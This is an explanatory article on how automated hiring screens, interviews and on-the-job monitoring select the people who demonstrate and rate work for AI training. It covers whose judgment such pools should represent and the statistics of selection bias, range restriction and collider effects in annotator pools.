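# How automated screening of demonstrators and raters shapes what AI models learn

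## How people are recruited to train AI models

AI models learn partly from people who show them how to carry out tasks or judge their attempts. These people include lawyers, physicians, poets and private detectives, and many work by the hour for companies that sell training data to AI laboratories. Software increasingly decides who gets this work. It reads résumés, conducts interviews, marks tests and monitors the people who get through. Automated screening therefore influences whose skills and judgments a model can learn.

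A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After pre-training, the model can continue any text but won't necessarily answer a question well. Developers therefore train it further with help from people. A *demonstrator* produces work for the model to imitate, such as an answer, a solution or, in robotics, a movement. A *rater* scores or compares what the model produces. Both are called *annotators*.

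### Demonstrations, ratings and rubrics

Demonstrations are the training data for *supervised fine-tuning*. A demonstrator receives a request, such as to explain a clause in a lease, and writes the answer that a good assistant would give. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each fragment of that answer more probable, given the request and the preceding text. The procedure doesn't separate the good parts of an answer from the bad ones, so the model is trained to reproduce the demonstrator's phrasing, preferred method and mistakes. Roboticists call the same procedure behavior cloning.

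Ratings feed *preference-based training*. A rater sees two answers to one request and picks the better. In the classic arrangement, developers collect many such choices and fit a *reward model* to them, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r. The usual formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

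If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50 percent chance of picking each one. The chance of picking the higher-scoring answer rises to 73 percent with a one-point lead and 88 percent with a two-point lead. Once the scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) shifts the language model toward answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on each comparison, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

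The formula has no term for who the rater was. If 60 percent of the choices made by the *pool* (all the annotators whose work enters a training set) favor short answers over long ones, the reward model will score short answers about 0.4 points higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes toward the higher score, and the finished model may give short answers nearly every time, rather than 60 percent of the time. If the pool favored long answers by the same margin, the model would lean toward long answers instead.

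Chatbots trained on ratings learned to sound clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work, Josh Dzieza reports in *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI laboratories have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what makes such work good. They write *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria with points attached. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, compared a rubric to a professor's scheme for grading essays in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler, recorded October 2025). A poet might award points if a poem evokes a certain idea and deduct them for a certain style. The model attempts the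 task many times and learns from the score each attempt receives. Foody considers such measures of success more valuable than examples of finished work.

A person who writes a rubric is effectively an indirect rater, whose idea of good work can be used to grade many answers they never see. But they can pass on only what they can put into written criteria. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing Foody, objected that for Kant, taste was what no rubric could capture. Foody replied that people with taste could instead choose between pairs of answers until the model learns their preferences.

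In practice, the roles overlap. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. Some wrote rubrics, while others graded the rubrics or used them to grade chatbots. Some wrote the ideal answer, called a "golden output", and others wrote out the reasoning behind it step by step, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud. Workers also write "stumpers", which are requests designed to make the model fail.

### From the advertisement to the trial task

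Mercor began in 2023 as a hiring platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies. AI developers then started asking it for professionals who could produce training data, and so many asked that it changed its business. By July 2026 the company was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $4 million a day, according to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026), which takes the figure from The New York Times.

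Dzieza's feature describes one recruit under the pseudonym Katya. She had been a freelance journalist, then moved into content marketing, where AI automated much of the work. On LinkedIn, a company called Crossing Hurdles advertised copywriting jobs from $45 an hour, and Katya was "desperate enough to click". The link led to Mercor, where a page asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI named Melvin, and she closed the tab. Some weeks later, still unemployed and needing a new place to live, she received an invitation to apply and went through with it.

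Selection began before Melvin asked any questions. Katya applied because she needed money, and a copywriter with a secure job would probably have ignored the advertisement. Advertisements also set requirements. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* role pays $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. Applicants need a recent Apple computer and either a recent or current master's degree or a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" plus two to three years of experience. At micro1, a competing supplier, applicants first answer questions about their country of residence and expected pay.

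Mercor says its software next extracts the applicant's experience from the résumé and uses it to match people to jobs. Applicants who use LinkedIn's quick-apply button first have their profile and résumé screened, and only strong matches receive a link to continue. In its application guide, the company asks for a text-based PDF of one or two pages, without images or tables, so that the system can read it.

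Next comes the AI interview, which Mercor calls "the standard and only method for screening candidates". It usually takes about 20 minutes, though the generalist advertisement lists three. The program generates questions from the résumé and the job description, transcribes the replies and scores them. Katya heard a male voice with no face ask specific questions about her career, and found the experience odd but on the whole pleasant. Interviews are in English unless the listing says otherwise. Applicants need a working microphone and camera and a quiet room, and the company warns them that the interviewer may cut in after a long silence. They can retake an interview up to three times. Only the latest attempt counts, although hiring managers can see how many there were.

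Some of these conditions could affect who passes for reasons that have little to do with the job. A careful person who thinks before speaking may do badly in a conversation that penalizes pauses but be very good at writing rubrics. Mercor states that age, gender and ethnicity are never part of the evaluation, but leaving them out does not guarantee that groups pass at equal rates. Another company, micro1, calls its interviews fairer than résumés, a claim that a hiring experiment has partly tested.

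The skills test is closer to the actual work. The interview at micro1 covers three to five skills for five to seven minutes each, while software monitors the webcam and screen for cheating. Engineers then do a coding exercise, and all expert applicants complete a sample annotation task that software scores. Mercor uses the same test for many jobs, so anyone who passes a recommended test is considered for new roles that use it, even without applying. Most of its tests can be submitted only once. *Assessments*, a guide from the smaller supplier AfterQuery, describes an unpaid test that applicants cannot retake and after which they are not told whether they passed.

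Some applicants also do a trial task. Mercor pays for one trial per person, typically four to six hours of work resembling the real project. A project lead reviews the work, gives no individual feedback and may reject the applicant. Not everyone goes through every stage. Katya received an offer by email a few weeks after her interview. It required her to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software.

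### Where people still decide

People handle part of the process. Recruiters at micro1 read the AI interviewer's report. Mercor's reviewers may check test answers, and project leads judge the trials. In Mercor's Instant Offers feature, a matching system marks people as prequalified based on their earlier interviews, tests and availability, and a hiring manager may then make them an offer.

Mercor also pays people to conduct interviews, although its guide describes another method as the only one. Its advertisement *EPM Recruiter* offers experienced interviewers $50 to $60 an hour to help select a "high-priority" panel of experts in law, finance, healthcare and engineering. The interviewers hold structured conversations of about 20 minutes with experts who are already on a shortlist, assess them against a rubric that the company provides, and sort them into "advance", "hold" and "pass". Human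 recruiters mostly seem to be involved near the end of the process, choosing among candidates who have passed earlier steps. micro1 says it interviews thousands of applicants for each opening. A recruiter is unlikely to read thousands of reports with equal care, so automatic scores probably account for most rejections even where a person makes the final decision.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice. Mercor does not disclose test scores, and because it reuses interview results, one poor interview can hurt an applicant's chances across multiple listings. The supplier never sees the work that a rejected applicant would have done.

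### Scoring and removal on the job

Screening continues after workers are hired. Katya joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and rubrics, which other workers then reviewed. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager soon announced that it was cancelled. She next graded chatbot conversations, many of which seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English. Tasks appeared at short notice, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out. Her third project resembled the first, but she also had to stump the model, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

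A program called Insightful records the time and activity of Mercor's contractors while they work. Mercor reviews the logs every week and may deduct hours in which the screenshots show no activity, unrelated tasks or forbidden use of AI. Models also check the work, and Foody said they help to catch experts who are tired or not making an effort. Chris, a television writer in Dzieza's feature, saw colleagues mention in the project chat that a task had run over its time limit, and the next day they were gone. He began switching the timer off while he read instructions so that he would look faster than he was.

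Mercor's rules allow removal for missed deadlines, substandard work and repeated revisions. A project lead may first offer a short trial period with set goals. The project team makes the final decision, which the support desk cannot overturn. Turing's *Project Offboarding* rules out a return to the same project, while iMerit's *Project Release and Termination* leaves open the possibility of work on other projects. Some removals follow from low agreement with other annotators, but many happen because the client has changed its plans or the budget has run out. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

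Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell, and that newcomers replaced those who could not keep up. People who agree to speak to a reporter may have had worse experiences than most. But if the pattern is common, lasting as an annotator depends more on working fast and being available at short notice in the evening than on the expertise that the advertisements ask for.

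### What people still teach the leading models

Human work is one of several sources of training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Their system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, describes their training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that models generate. That card and the cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each have a section on crowd workers. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists more specific tasks for these workers, who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior.

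Models now do some of the rating, guided by written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model, instead of a human rater, decides which of two answers fits them better. Those choices then train the reward model, just as human choices would. The original experiments used AI feedback to make the model harmless and kept human raters for helpfulness. Anthropic still uses such a document. The Sonnet 5 card discusses the model's Constitution, which includes hard constraints that the model must follow even if it considers them unethical. People still influence the ratings, though less directly, by writing the principles and by producing the work from which the model that applies them has learned.

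The evidence for OpenAI and Google comes from reporters. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relays accounts that OpenAI was working with Juilliard School music students on composition, and with former investment bankers on the tasks of junior staff. The publication Human Resources Director cites a 2025 investigation by The Guardian into contractors who rated the output of Google's Gemini. One contractor's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. These reports are evidence that people took part, but they can't be used to determine how much of a model's behavior traces back to them.

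Annotators sometimes use AI for work that is sold as human. Suppliers forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. A retail expert in Dzieza's feature turned to chatbots when the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked them how to make her request harder for them to answer, and asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI.

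People who apply to train AI models face a *screen*, which is any rule or program that decides who enters the pool of workers or stays in it, whether it reads résumés or times tasks. The pool produces demonstrations, ratings and rubrics. Training on these data produces the *policy*, the trained model seen as a rule that chooses an output or action in each situation. A distortion introduced at one step may shrink or grow at the next. Researchers have so far measured the steps separately and have not followed one screen's effects all the way to a trained model.

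## What a pool of annotators is supposed to represent

A supplier that recruits only graduates of prestigious universities gets a pool unlike the general public. Whether that matters depends on what the pool is for. If the annotators check drug doses, the difference is probably welcome. If they decide which jokes are offensive, a chatbot may learn the standards of one social class. *Selection bias* is a difference between the pool and the *target population* (the people whose judgments or skills the pool should represent) caused by the selection method. Measuring it requires choosing a target population first.

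Developers rarely state why annotators' judgments should count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based training with a reward model.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the developer. A company can't judge a million answers itself, so it hires people to give the verdicts it would have given. If the company thinks they got one wrong, it has no reason to let that verdict stand.

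On the *evidence* view, annotators know something the developer doesn't, so their judgments give the developer a reason to change its mind. They may know a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether its members find a word offensive.

Under *authority*, annotators get to decide. Their verdict gives the developer a reason to act, even if it still thinks they are wrong, because of who they are rather than what they know. Coyne doesn't think a single annotator has this authority, but a group could have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to give them a say. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

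Each purpose calls for a different screen. Coyne's recommendations also cover two common tests, agreement among annotators and *gold labels*, which are answers the developer chooses in advance as correct.

| Purpose | Whom to admit | How to test them | How to combine disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Gold labels or agreement | Usually one verdict, with dissent treated as noise |
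| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither test | Keep the share who gave each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Neither test | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Suppose ten people judge a joke and six call it offensive. The developer can record either "offensive" or 0.6. Under extension, the annotators are meant to reproduce the developer's view, so some of the ten have misjudged it. If the developer instead wants to know what a community thinks, 0.6 is the relevant information, and rounding it up to "offensive" loses it.

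For factual questions, the argument for a majority verdict comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each annotator is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 percent. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, although weaker versions exist. Screening can make annotators' errors even less independent, because people who studied at the same few universities and impressed the same automated interviewer may share misconceptions. If they do, adding more of them makes the majority verdict only slightly more accurate.

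A project that gives up gold labels and agreement scores can still screen out careless work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, sometimes paired a chatbot's answer with one that it had written for a different request. Annotators rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97 percent of the time. A check like this can catch annotators who aren't reading the answers, and it doesn't depend on what they value.

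Extension may not require like-minded annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, which all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Agreement was 0.20 among people who gave their personal feeling, 0.15 among those who received only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among those who received detailed guidelines. A developer that wants annotators to apply its own standard can therefore do much of this by writing the standard down in detail. Outsiders can also read written guidelines and object to them, which is much harder with a preference hidden in hiring software.

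### The same screen under each purpose

A developer can screen applicants by asking them which remarks in a set are offensive and admitting only those whose answers match its own. OpenAI used agreement with its researchers as one criterion when it chose labelers in 2022, and acknowledged that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Instructions can serve a similar purpose. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a document that told the people training xAI's chatbot Grok to look out for "woke ideology".

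Under extension, the screen is sound because it selects people who will do what the developer wants. But if the developer wants its model to respect the community's views on what is offensive, it should look for people who know the community. Hiring people who share its current guesses about those views would preserve its mistakes.

Screening annotators for agreement with the developer is a doubtful way to gather evidence. Suppose 40 percent of a community finds a certain word offensive and the developer doesn't. The screen passes 90 percent of the applicants who agree with the developer and 30 percent of those who object to the word. Out of 100 applicants, 54 who tolerate the word and 12 who object to it get in, so objectors make up 18 percent of the pool. Hiring more people through the same screen makes this figure more precise but doesn't correct it. The screen could still do some good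 if agreement went with knowledge, since an applicant who recognizes an obscure slur on the developer's list may know more than one who doesn't. But the developer consulted annotators to find its own mistakes, and the screen excluded many of the people who could have identified them.

If the annotators are supposed to have authority, the screen undermines it, because that authority depends on representing the public independently of the developer, and the developer has removed members of the public for disagreeing with it. A government that let only its supporters vote could not cite the result as a mandate. Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". He also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its own choices as its annotators' and so appears less responsible for the harm those choices cause.

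### Representative and diverse pools

A representative pool of annotators roughly matches the makeup of a population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of relevant differences, in any proportions. People often ask for pools that are "representative and diverse" as if the two words meant the same thing.

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) describes a hypothetical population in which one ethnic group makes up 40 percent and three others 20 percent each. A representative pool of 100 people has 40 from the largest group and 20 from each of the others. A pool with 25 from each is more diverse in the sense of being balanced, but it underrepresents the largest group. The paper also describes "normic" diversity, which takes account of power. If the largest group has long dominated and one of the smaller groups has been shut out of important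 decisions, a pool with 60 people from the excluded group and none from the dominant one may count as more diverse than a pool with those numbers reversed, even though the two are equally balanced.

A developer needs a representative pool of annotators to learn what a community thinks, but a diverse pool to find ways its model could hurt people. A sample that mirrors the public might include only one wheelchair user, who would be outvoted when warning that a suggested route has stairs. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that disagreement is useful even when a question has a correct answer, because majority voting can discard the judgment of whoever knows most. They add that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee that a person has the insight associated with the group's position. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language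 Models* (2026) likewise separates diversity of groups from diversity of knowledge. A company that fills every demographic quota could therefore still hire only people who do well in the same kind of interview.

According to Röttger and colleagues, capturing the spread of opinion on a single item takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators. They mention one dataset that had 641 annotators but only 15 examples. If three people rate each answer, their ratings can't show what the public thinks of that answer, however carefully the developer chose the full pool.

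### Who should decide?

Few people would want a random sample of the public to settle a medication dosage, and some philosophers think an AI system's norms should likewise be left to people with ethical expertise. Steingrüber and Baum, who weigh this position against democratic ones, note that people sometimes vote against their own interests and that the jury theorem could support relying on a panel of experts as well. They also question whether a developer that imposes its values is coercing anyone. If an assistant refuses to order meat, the user can buy it in a shop or switch to another assistant. This defense depends on real alternatives, so it would weaken if competing developers hired annotators through the same suppliers and screening, and their assistants came to refuse the same things.

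Safety is another reason not to give a public panel the final decision. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements and set others aside. Its reviewers considered dangers that participants could not see by reading one conversation at a time, such as whether a permissive rule would enable mass manipulation. That is a good reason to overrule a panel, but it means that OpenAI treated the public's views as evidence and kept the authority to decide.

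Coyne adds that when a developer makes the decisions, everyone knows whom to blame for the harm, and that the developer's own reputation depends on how its chatbot talks. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, goes further, opposing the general call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, which he thinks rests on weak grounds.

On the other side, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, quoted by Steingrüber and Baum, fear "unjust value imposition or even domination" when a system follows a single moral scheme. Linus Huang and colleagues expect that values chosen without a broad democratic process will favor particular groups and deepen existing inequalities. Fazelpour and Fleisher point to cases in which narrow judgment has already done damage, with moderation models mislabeling African American English as toxic or failing to recognize homophobic posts as hate speech. This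 is probably the hardest objection for a developer to dismiss, because even a company that cares only about its own standards would want its models to detect abuse correctly. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratization that they consider misconceptions, though they allow that it may have drawbacks.

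Even a perfectly representative pool of raters might not give the public much say. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022) objects to treating democracy as majority voting and a search for the most popular policy. A rater who chooses between two answers can't argue with the other raters or propose a third. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that where reasonable people disagree about morality, human feedback provides neither sufficient grounds for believing an answer is right nor political legitimacy.

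Steingrüber and Baum reply that rating is a technique for putting norms into a system and leaves open who chooses the norms. A representative assembly, for instance, could write rules for annotators to apply. The annotators would then be extending the assembly's judgment, so a screen for agreement would be sound again, provided the gold labels came from the assembly's rules. For contested values, this looks more promising than asking hourly workers to stand in for the public. But the assembly's procedures would need a justification too, and its members might agree on too little to guide a chatbot.

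### When one rating mixes fact, taste and values

Coyne's main advice is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a purpose for each. He would leave the chatbot's tone to the developer, ask knowledgeable people about dosages, survey the community about offensive lyrics, and give the public authority over political controversies.

When raters give each answer a single overall rating, a developer can't choose different raters for accuracy, tone and moral questions. A screen that the developer can justify for one of these also determines who judges the others. Suppose one answer about a painkiller is curt and correct, and another is friendly, confident and wrong about the dose. If seven raters in ten pick the friendly answer, the reward model will score it about 0.85 points higher, and the data won't show that the other three had checked the dose. Replacing all ten with pharmacists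 would probably fix the error, but pharmacists would then also decide the chatbot's tone and any moral question in the same batch.

Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores hide factual errors. One group of annotators rated answers from 1 to 5, while another marked specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers also checked answers carefully themselves and found that annotators missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive.

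Asking annotators about each quality separately helps. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), which compares speech samples, ratings on five dimensions predicted listeners' overall preference about 92 percent of the time, so splitting the judgment lost little information. But impressions carry over from one question to the next. Hosking's annotators found more factual errors in the mismatched answers, although answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. In *SurveyLens* (2026), which tests automatically written literature surveys, experts picked the same winner for outline and content 69 percent of the time. The paper suggests that headings swayed their view of the content, though a system that organizes well may also write well. Hiring a separate pool for each dimension wouldn't entirely solve this, because annotators checking facts could still be swayed by a confident tone.

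Raters scoring the same dimension may also be judging different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, even if each rater is consistent. Other ratings may express no preference, as when someone has to score a routine greeting. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The old verdicts depended on people who may have had no settled view for a developer to learn from or defer to, though the new ones aren't necessarily better.

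Someone must then decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne accepts this and suggests asking again whether extension, evidence or authority should settle it. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* argues that combining people's views can't bypass "deep normative commitments", and neither can sorting questions into dimensions. Coyne would have the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, though he grants that there is a correct answer. A developer could instead call it a factual question and send it to experts. Developers currently choose these labels, and so determine who gets into the pool.

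## How selection shifts the average of a group

A developer that has decided whose judgment it wants needs to know how far a screen shifts the pool away from those people. The shift depends on how strongly the trait of interest correlates with the chance of passing the screen, and on how few people pass. A short formula combines these two factors for any trait and any screen.

### The covariance identity

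Give every applicant a trait X, such as strictness about offensive speech, and a chance p of passing the screen. An applicant with a 90 percent chance is three times as likely to end up in the pool as one with a 30 percent chance, so the pool's average counts each applicant in proportion to p:

average X in the pool = average of (p × X) / average of p

Subtracting the average of X among all applicants gives

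average X in the pool − average X among applicants = covariance of X and p / average of p

The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is the numerator after the subtraction.

We can test the formula on the previous section's example, in which 40 percent of applicants objected to a word. The screen passed 30 percent of the objectors and 90 percent of everyone else. Let X be 1 for an objector and 0 for anyone else. The average chance of passing, p, is 0.66 and the average of p × X is 0.12, so the covariance is 0.12 − 0.40 × 0.66 = −0.144. Dividing by 0.66 gives a change of −0.218 in the objectors' share, which falls from 40 percent to 18 percent, as before.

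If the chance of passing a screen depends on anything correlated with X, such as education or where people grew up, the screen will shift the group's average X, even if nobody designed it to measure X.

The amount of work a person does can replace p. Suppose 50 strict raters supply 500 ratings each and 50 lenient raters supply 1,000 each. Half the raters are strict, but they supply only a third of the ratings. On projects where workers race to claim tasks, the training data therefore overrepresent the fastest workers, even if the list of workers looks balanced.

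### A cutoff on a score

Many screens rank applicants and accept those at the top. Suppose 10,000 people apply to rate chatbot answers, an automated interview scores each one, and the 400 with the highest scores, the top 4 percent, get in. The supplier designed the score to measure communication skills, but higher scorers also tend to be a little stricter about offensive speech, with a correlation of 0.1. This correlation is weak. If you picked two applicants at random, the one with the higher score would also be the stricter one about 53 percent of the time.

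The example is invented, and it assumes that score and strictness both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. It measures each in standard deviations from the applicants' average. For a normal score, the people above a cutoff c have an average of

φ(c) / share who pass, where φ(c) = e^(−c²/2) / √(2π)

Here φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. It appears because adding up all the scores above c, each weighted by how common it is, gives φ(c). The top 4 percent starts 1.75 standard deviations above the average, where the curve has a height of 0.0862. Dividing 0.0862 by 0.04 gives an average score of 2.15 for this group.

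Selecting on the score shifts average strictness less. An applicant's strictness is 0.1 times their score plus a remainder unrelated to the score. The remainder still averages zero after selection, so the pool's average strictness is 0.1 × 2.15, or 0.215 standard deviations above the applicants' average. The share of people stricter than the average applicant rises from 50 percent to about 58.5 percent.

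Breeders use the same arithmetic when they keep only their best plants or animals. The average scores below come from one of their tables, in Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*. The other columns follow from the correlation of 0.1.

| Share who pass | Their average score | Their average strictness | Share on the stricter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 53% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.14 | 56% |
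| 10% | 1.76 | 0.18 | 57% |
| 4% | 2.15 | 0.22 | 59% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.34 | 63% |

Tightening the screen has diminishing returns. Mackay (2020), in *Selection intensity*, a manual for plant breeders, notes that going from the best two in a million to the best one in a million raises the average by only 3 percent. This somewhat limits unwanted side effects too. Admitting 1 percent instead of 4 percent adds only about 0.05 to the pool's strictness, whereas doubling the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 would double the shift. A supplier worried about such effects should probably examine what its score picks up before considering how many people it turns away.

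Even a shift from 50 to 58.5 percent can matter, because preference-based training can amplify a small majority, as with the short answers in the first section. If everyone on the stricter side picks the more cautious of two answers and everyone else picks the blunter one, all the applicants together would produce a tie, but the pool would put the cautious answer about 0.34 points ahead.

Multiplying by 0.1 works only if strictness rises steadily with the score. If only the very best interviewees were unusually strict, selecting the top scorers could raise average strictness much more than this calculation predicts. The covariance identity would still hold, but a single correlation would not be enough to calculate the covariance.

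### How much a large pool is worth

If each of the 400 raters supplies 1,000 ratings, the developer has 400,000 ratings, but even that many may give a poor estimate of how strict the applicants are on average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how much information such a dataset provides.

Meng starts from the covariance identity but replaces each person's chance of getting in with what actually happened: R is 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. If f is the share of the population in the data, the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so dividing by f gives

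error of the average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation between the trait and being in the data, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*. The middle term depends on how much of the population the data cover. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the trait, which matters because an average is harder to estimate when people differ a lot. The equation is exact for any dataset, as long as the recorded answers are true.

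In the example, f is 0.04, so the middle term is 4.90, and σ is 1. An error of 0.215 therefore gives ρ = 0.044. ρ is less than 0.1 because a pass or fail result keeps only part of the information in the score.

Meng's *effective sample size* is the size of the random sample that would have the same typical error:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The 400 raters estimate the true average about as accurately as a random sample of 22 people would. A random sample of that size typically misses by 1/√22, or 0.21 standard deviations, which is about how far off the pool's average is. Extra ratings from the same 400 people don't help, because they only measure the wrong group more precisely. Recruiting more people through the same screen doesn't help either. A million applicants would yield 40,000 raters, whose average would still be only about as accurate as that of 22 randomly chosen people.

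The larger pool is more misleading, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). The applicants' average strictness is zero by definition, but an analyst who treated the 400 raters as a random sample would put it between 0.12 and 0.31. With 40,000 raters, the same calculation gives a narrower range, from about 0.205 to 0.225.

His main evidence is the 2016 US presidential election. Trump supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference in a large survey, with a ρ of about −0.005. With a ρ of that size, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same analysis to a poll on the 2024 election and calculates that in the biggest states the effective sample was over 99 percent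 smaller than the actual one.

These calculations were possible because the election results were known. Nobody can estimate ρ from the data alone, since the data include only people who were selected, and annotation has no equivalent of an election result. A supplier that wants to know ρ for strictness needs an outside measurement, such as the strictness of the applicants it rejected.

The statistician Leslie Kish devised an older version of effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's version accounts only for the precision lost by weighting people unequally, not for selection bias. If the 400 raters were weighted equally, their effective sample size under Kish's version would be 400. Meng's version also works for weighted averages, and *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) shows that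 it stays valid when the answers contain errors, as ratings surely do.

A small reduction in ρ can noticeably increase the effective size, which depends on the square of ρ. If the supplier changed its interview so that the score correlated 0.08 with strictness instead of 0.1, the pool's effective size would be 34 people instead of 22. This analysis concerns averages, so it fits a reward model, which roughly tallies votes, better than it fits supervised fine-tuning, where one excellent demonstration might teach a model something that a hundred average ones don't.

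### False and hidden relationships in the pool

Selection can also change how traits relate to each other. When two traits both influence who gets in, admission is what statisticians call a *collider*, and looking only at the people who got in can create a correlation between the traits even if they are unrelated among all applicants. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) observe in *Collider scope* that researchers readily accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong averages but often assume that associations between variables are unaffected.

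Suppose half of all applicants have medical training, half write clearly, and the two traits are unrelated. Out of 400 applicants, 100 have both traits, 100 have only medical training, 100 have only clear writing, and 100 have neither. The supplier admits anyone with at least one trait. Half of the 200 admitted applicants with medical training write clearly, compared with all 100 of those without it, because the supplier rejected everyone who had neither trait.

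Each trait has an average of 2/3 in the pool, and 1/3 of the people have both, so the covariance is 1/3 − (2/3 × 2/3) = −1/9. The variance of each trait is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is (−1/9) ÷ (2/9) = −0.5. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes the same effect at a university that admits people for academic or sporting ability, where the athletes on campus look less academic even though the two abilities are unrelated among applicants.

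Anyone who studied only the pool could conclude that medical training makes people write worse. A model trained on the pool's demonstrations might also learn to associate medical content with clumsy writing, though this is only a guess.

Selecting on a score that adds several qualities together has the same effect, often more strongly. If the interview score were the sum of two unrelated, equally weighted qualities, such as fluency and subject knowledge, their correlation among the top 4 percent would be −0.77. The correlation is negative because the less fluent an applicant is, the more they have to know to get in.

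*Range restriction* hides relationships that do exist. Everyone in the pool has a high score, so scores vary much less there than among applicants. For the top 4 percent, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.36 of its original size. If r is a score's correlation with some outcome among applicants and u is the ratio of the two standard deviations, then

correlation in the pool = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

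A score that correlates 0.5 with the quality of people's work among all applicants will correlate only about 0.20 among those who passed. A supplier could easily scrap a good test because it barely predicts performance among people who all did well on it.

The same effect can conceal a bias. Among the 400 raters, the correlation between score and strictness drops from 0.1 to less than 0.04, and chance alone often produces correlations of 0.05 in either direction in a group that size. A supplier that checked its pool for a link between score and strictness would probably find none, even though selecting on the score has already moved the average strictness by 0.215. The supplier can undo the shrinkage in the correlation by running the formula backward, but only if it kept every applicant's score and selected raters on that score alone. Even then, with 400 people the answer would be very uncertain.

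### Applicants whose work nobody sees

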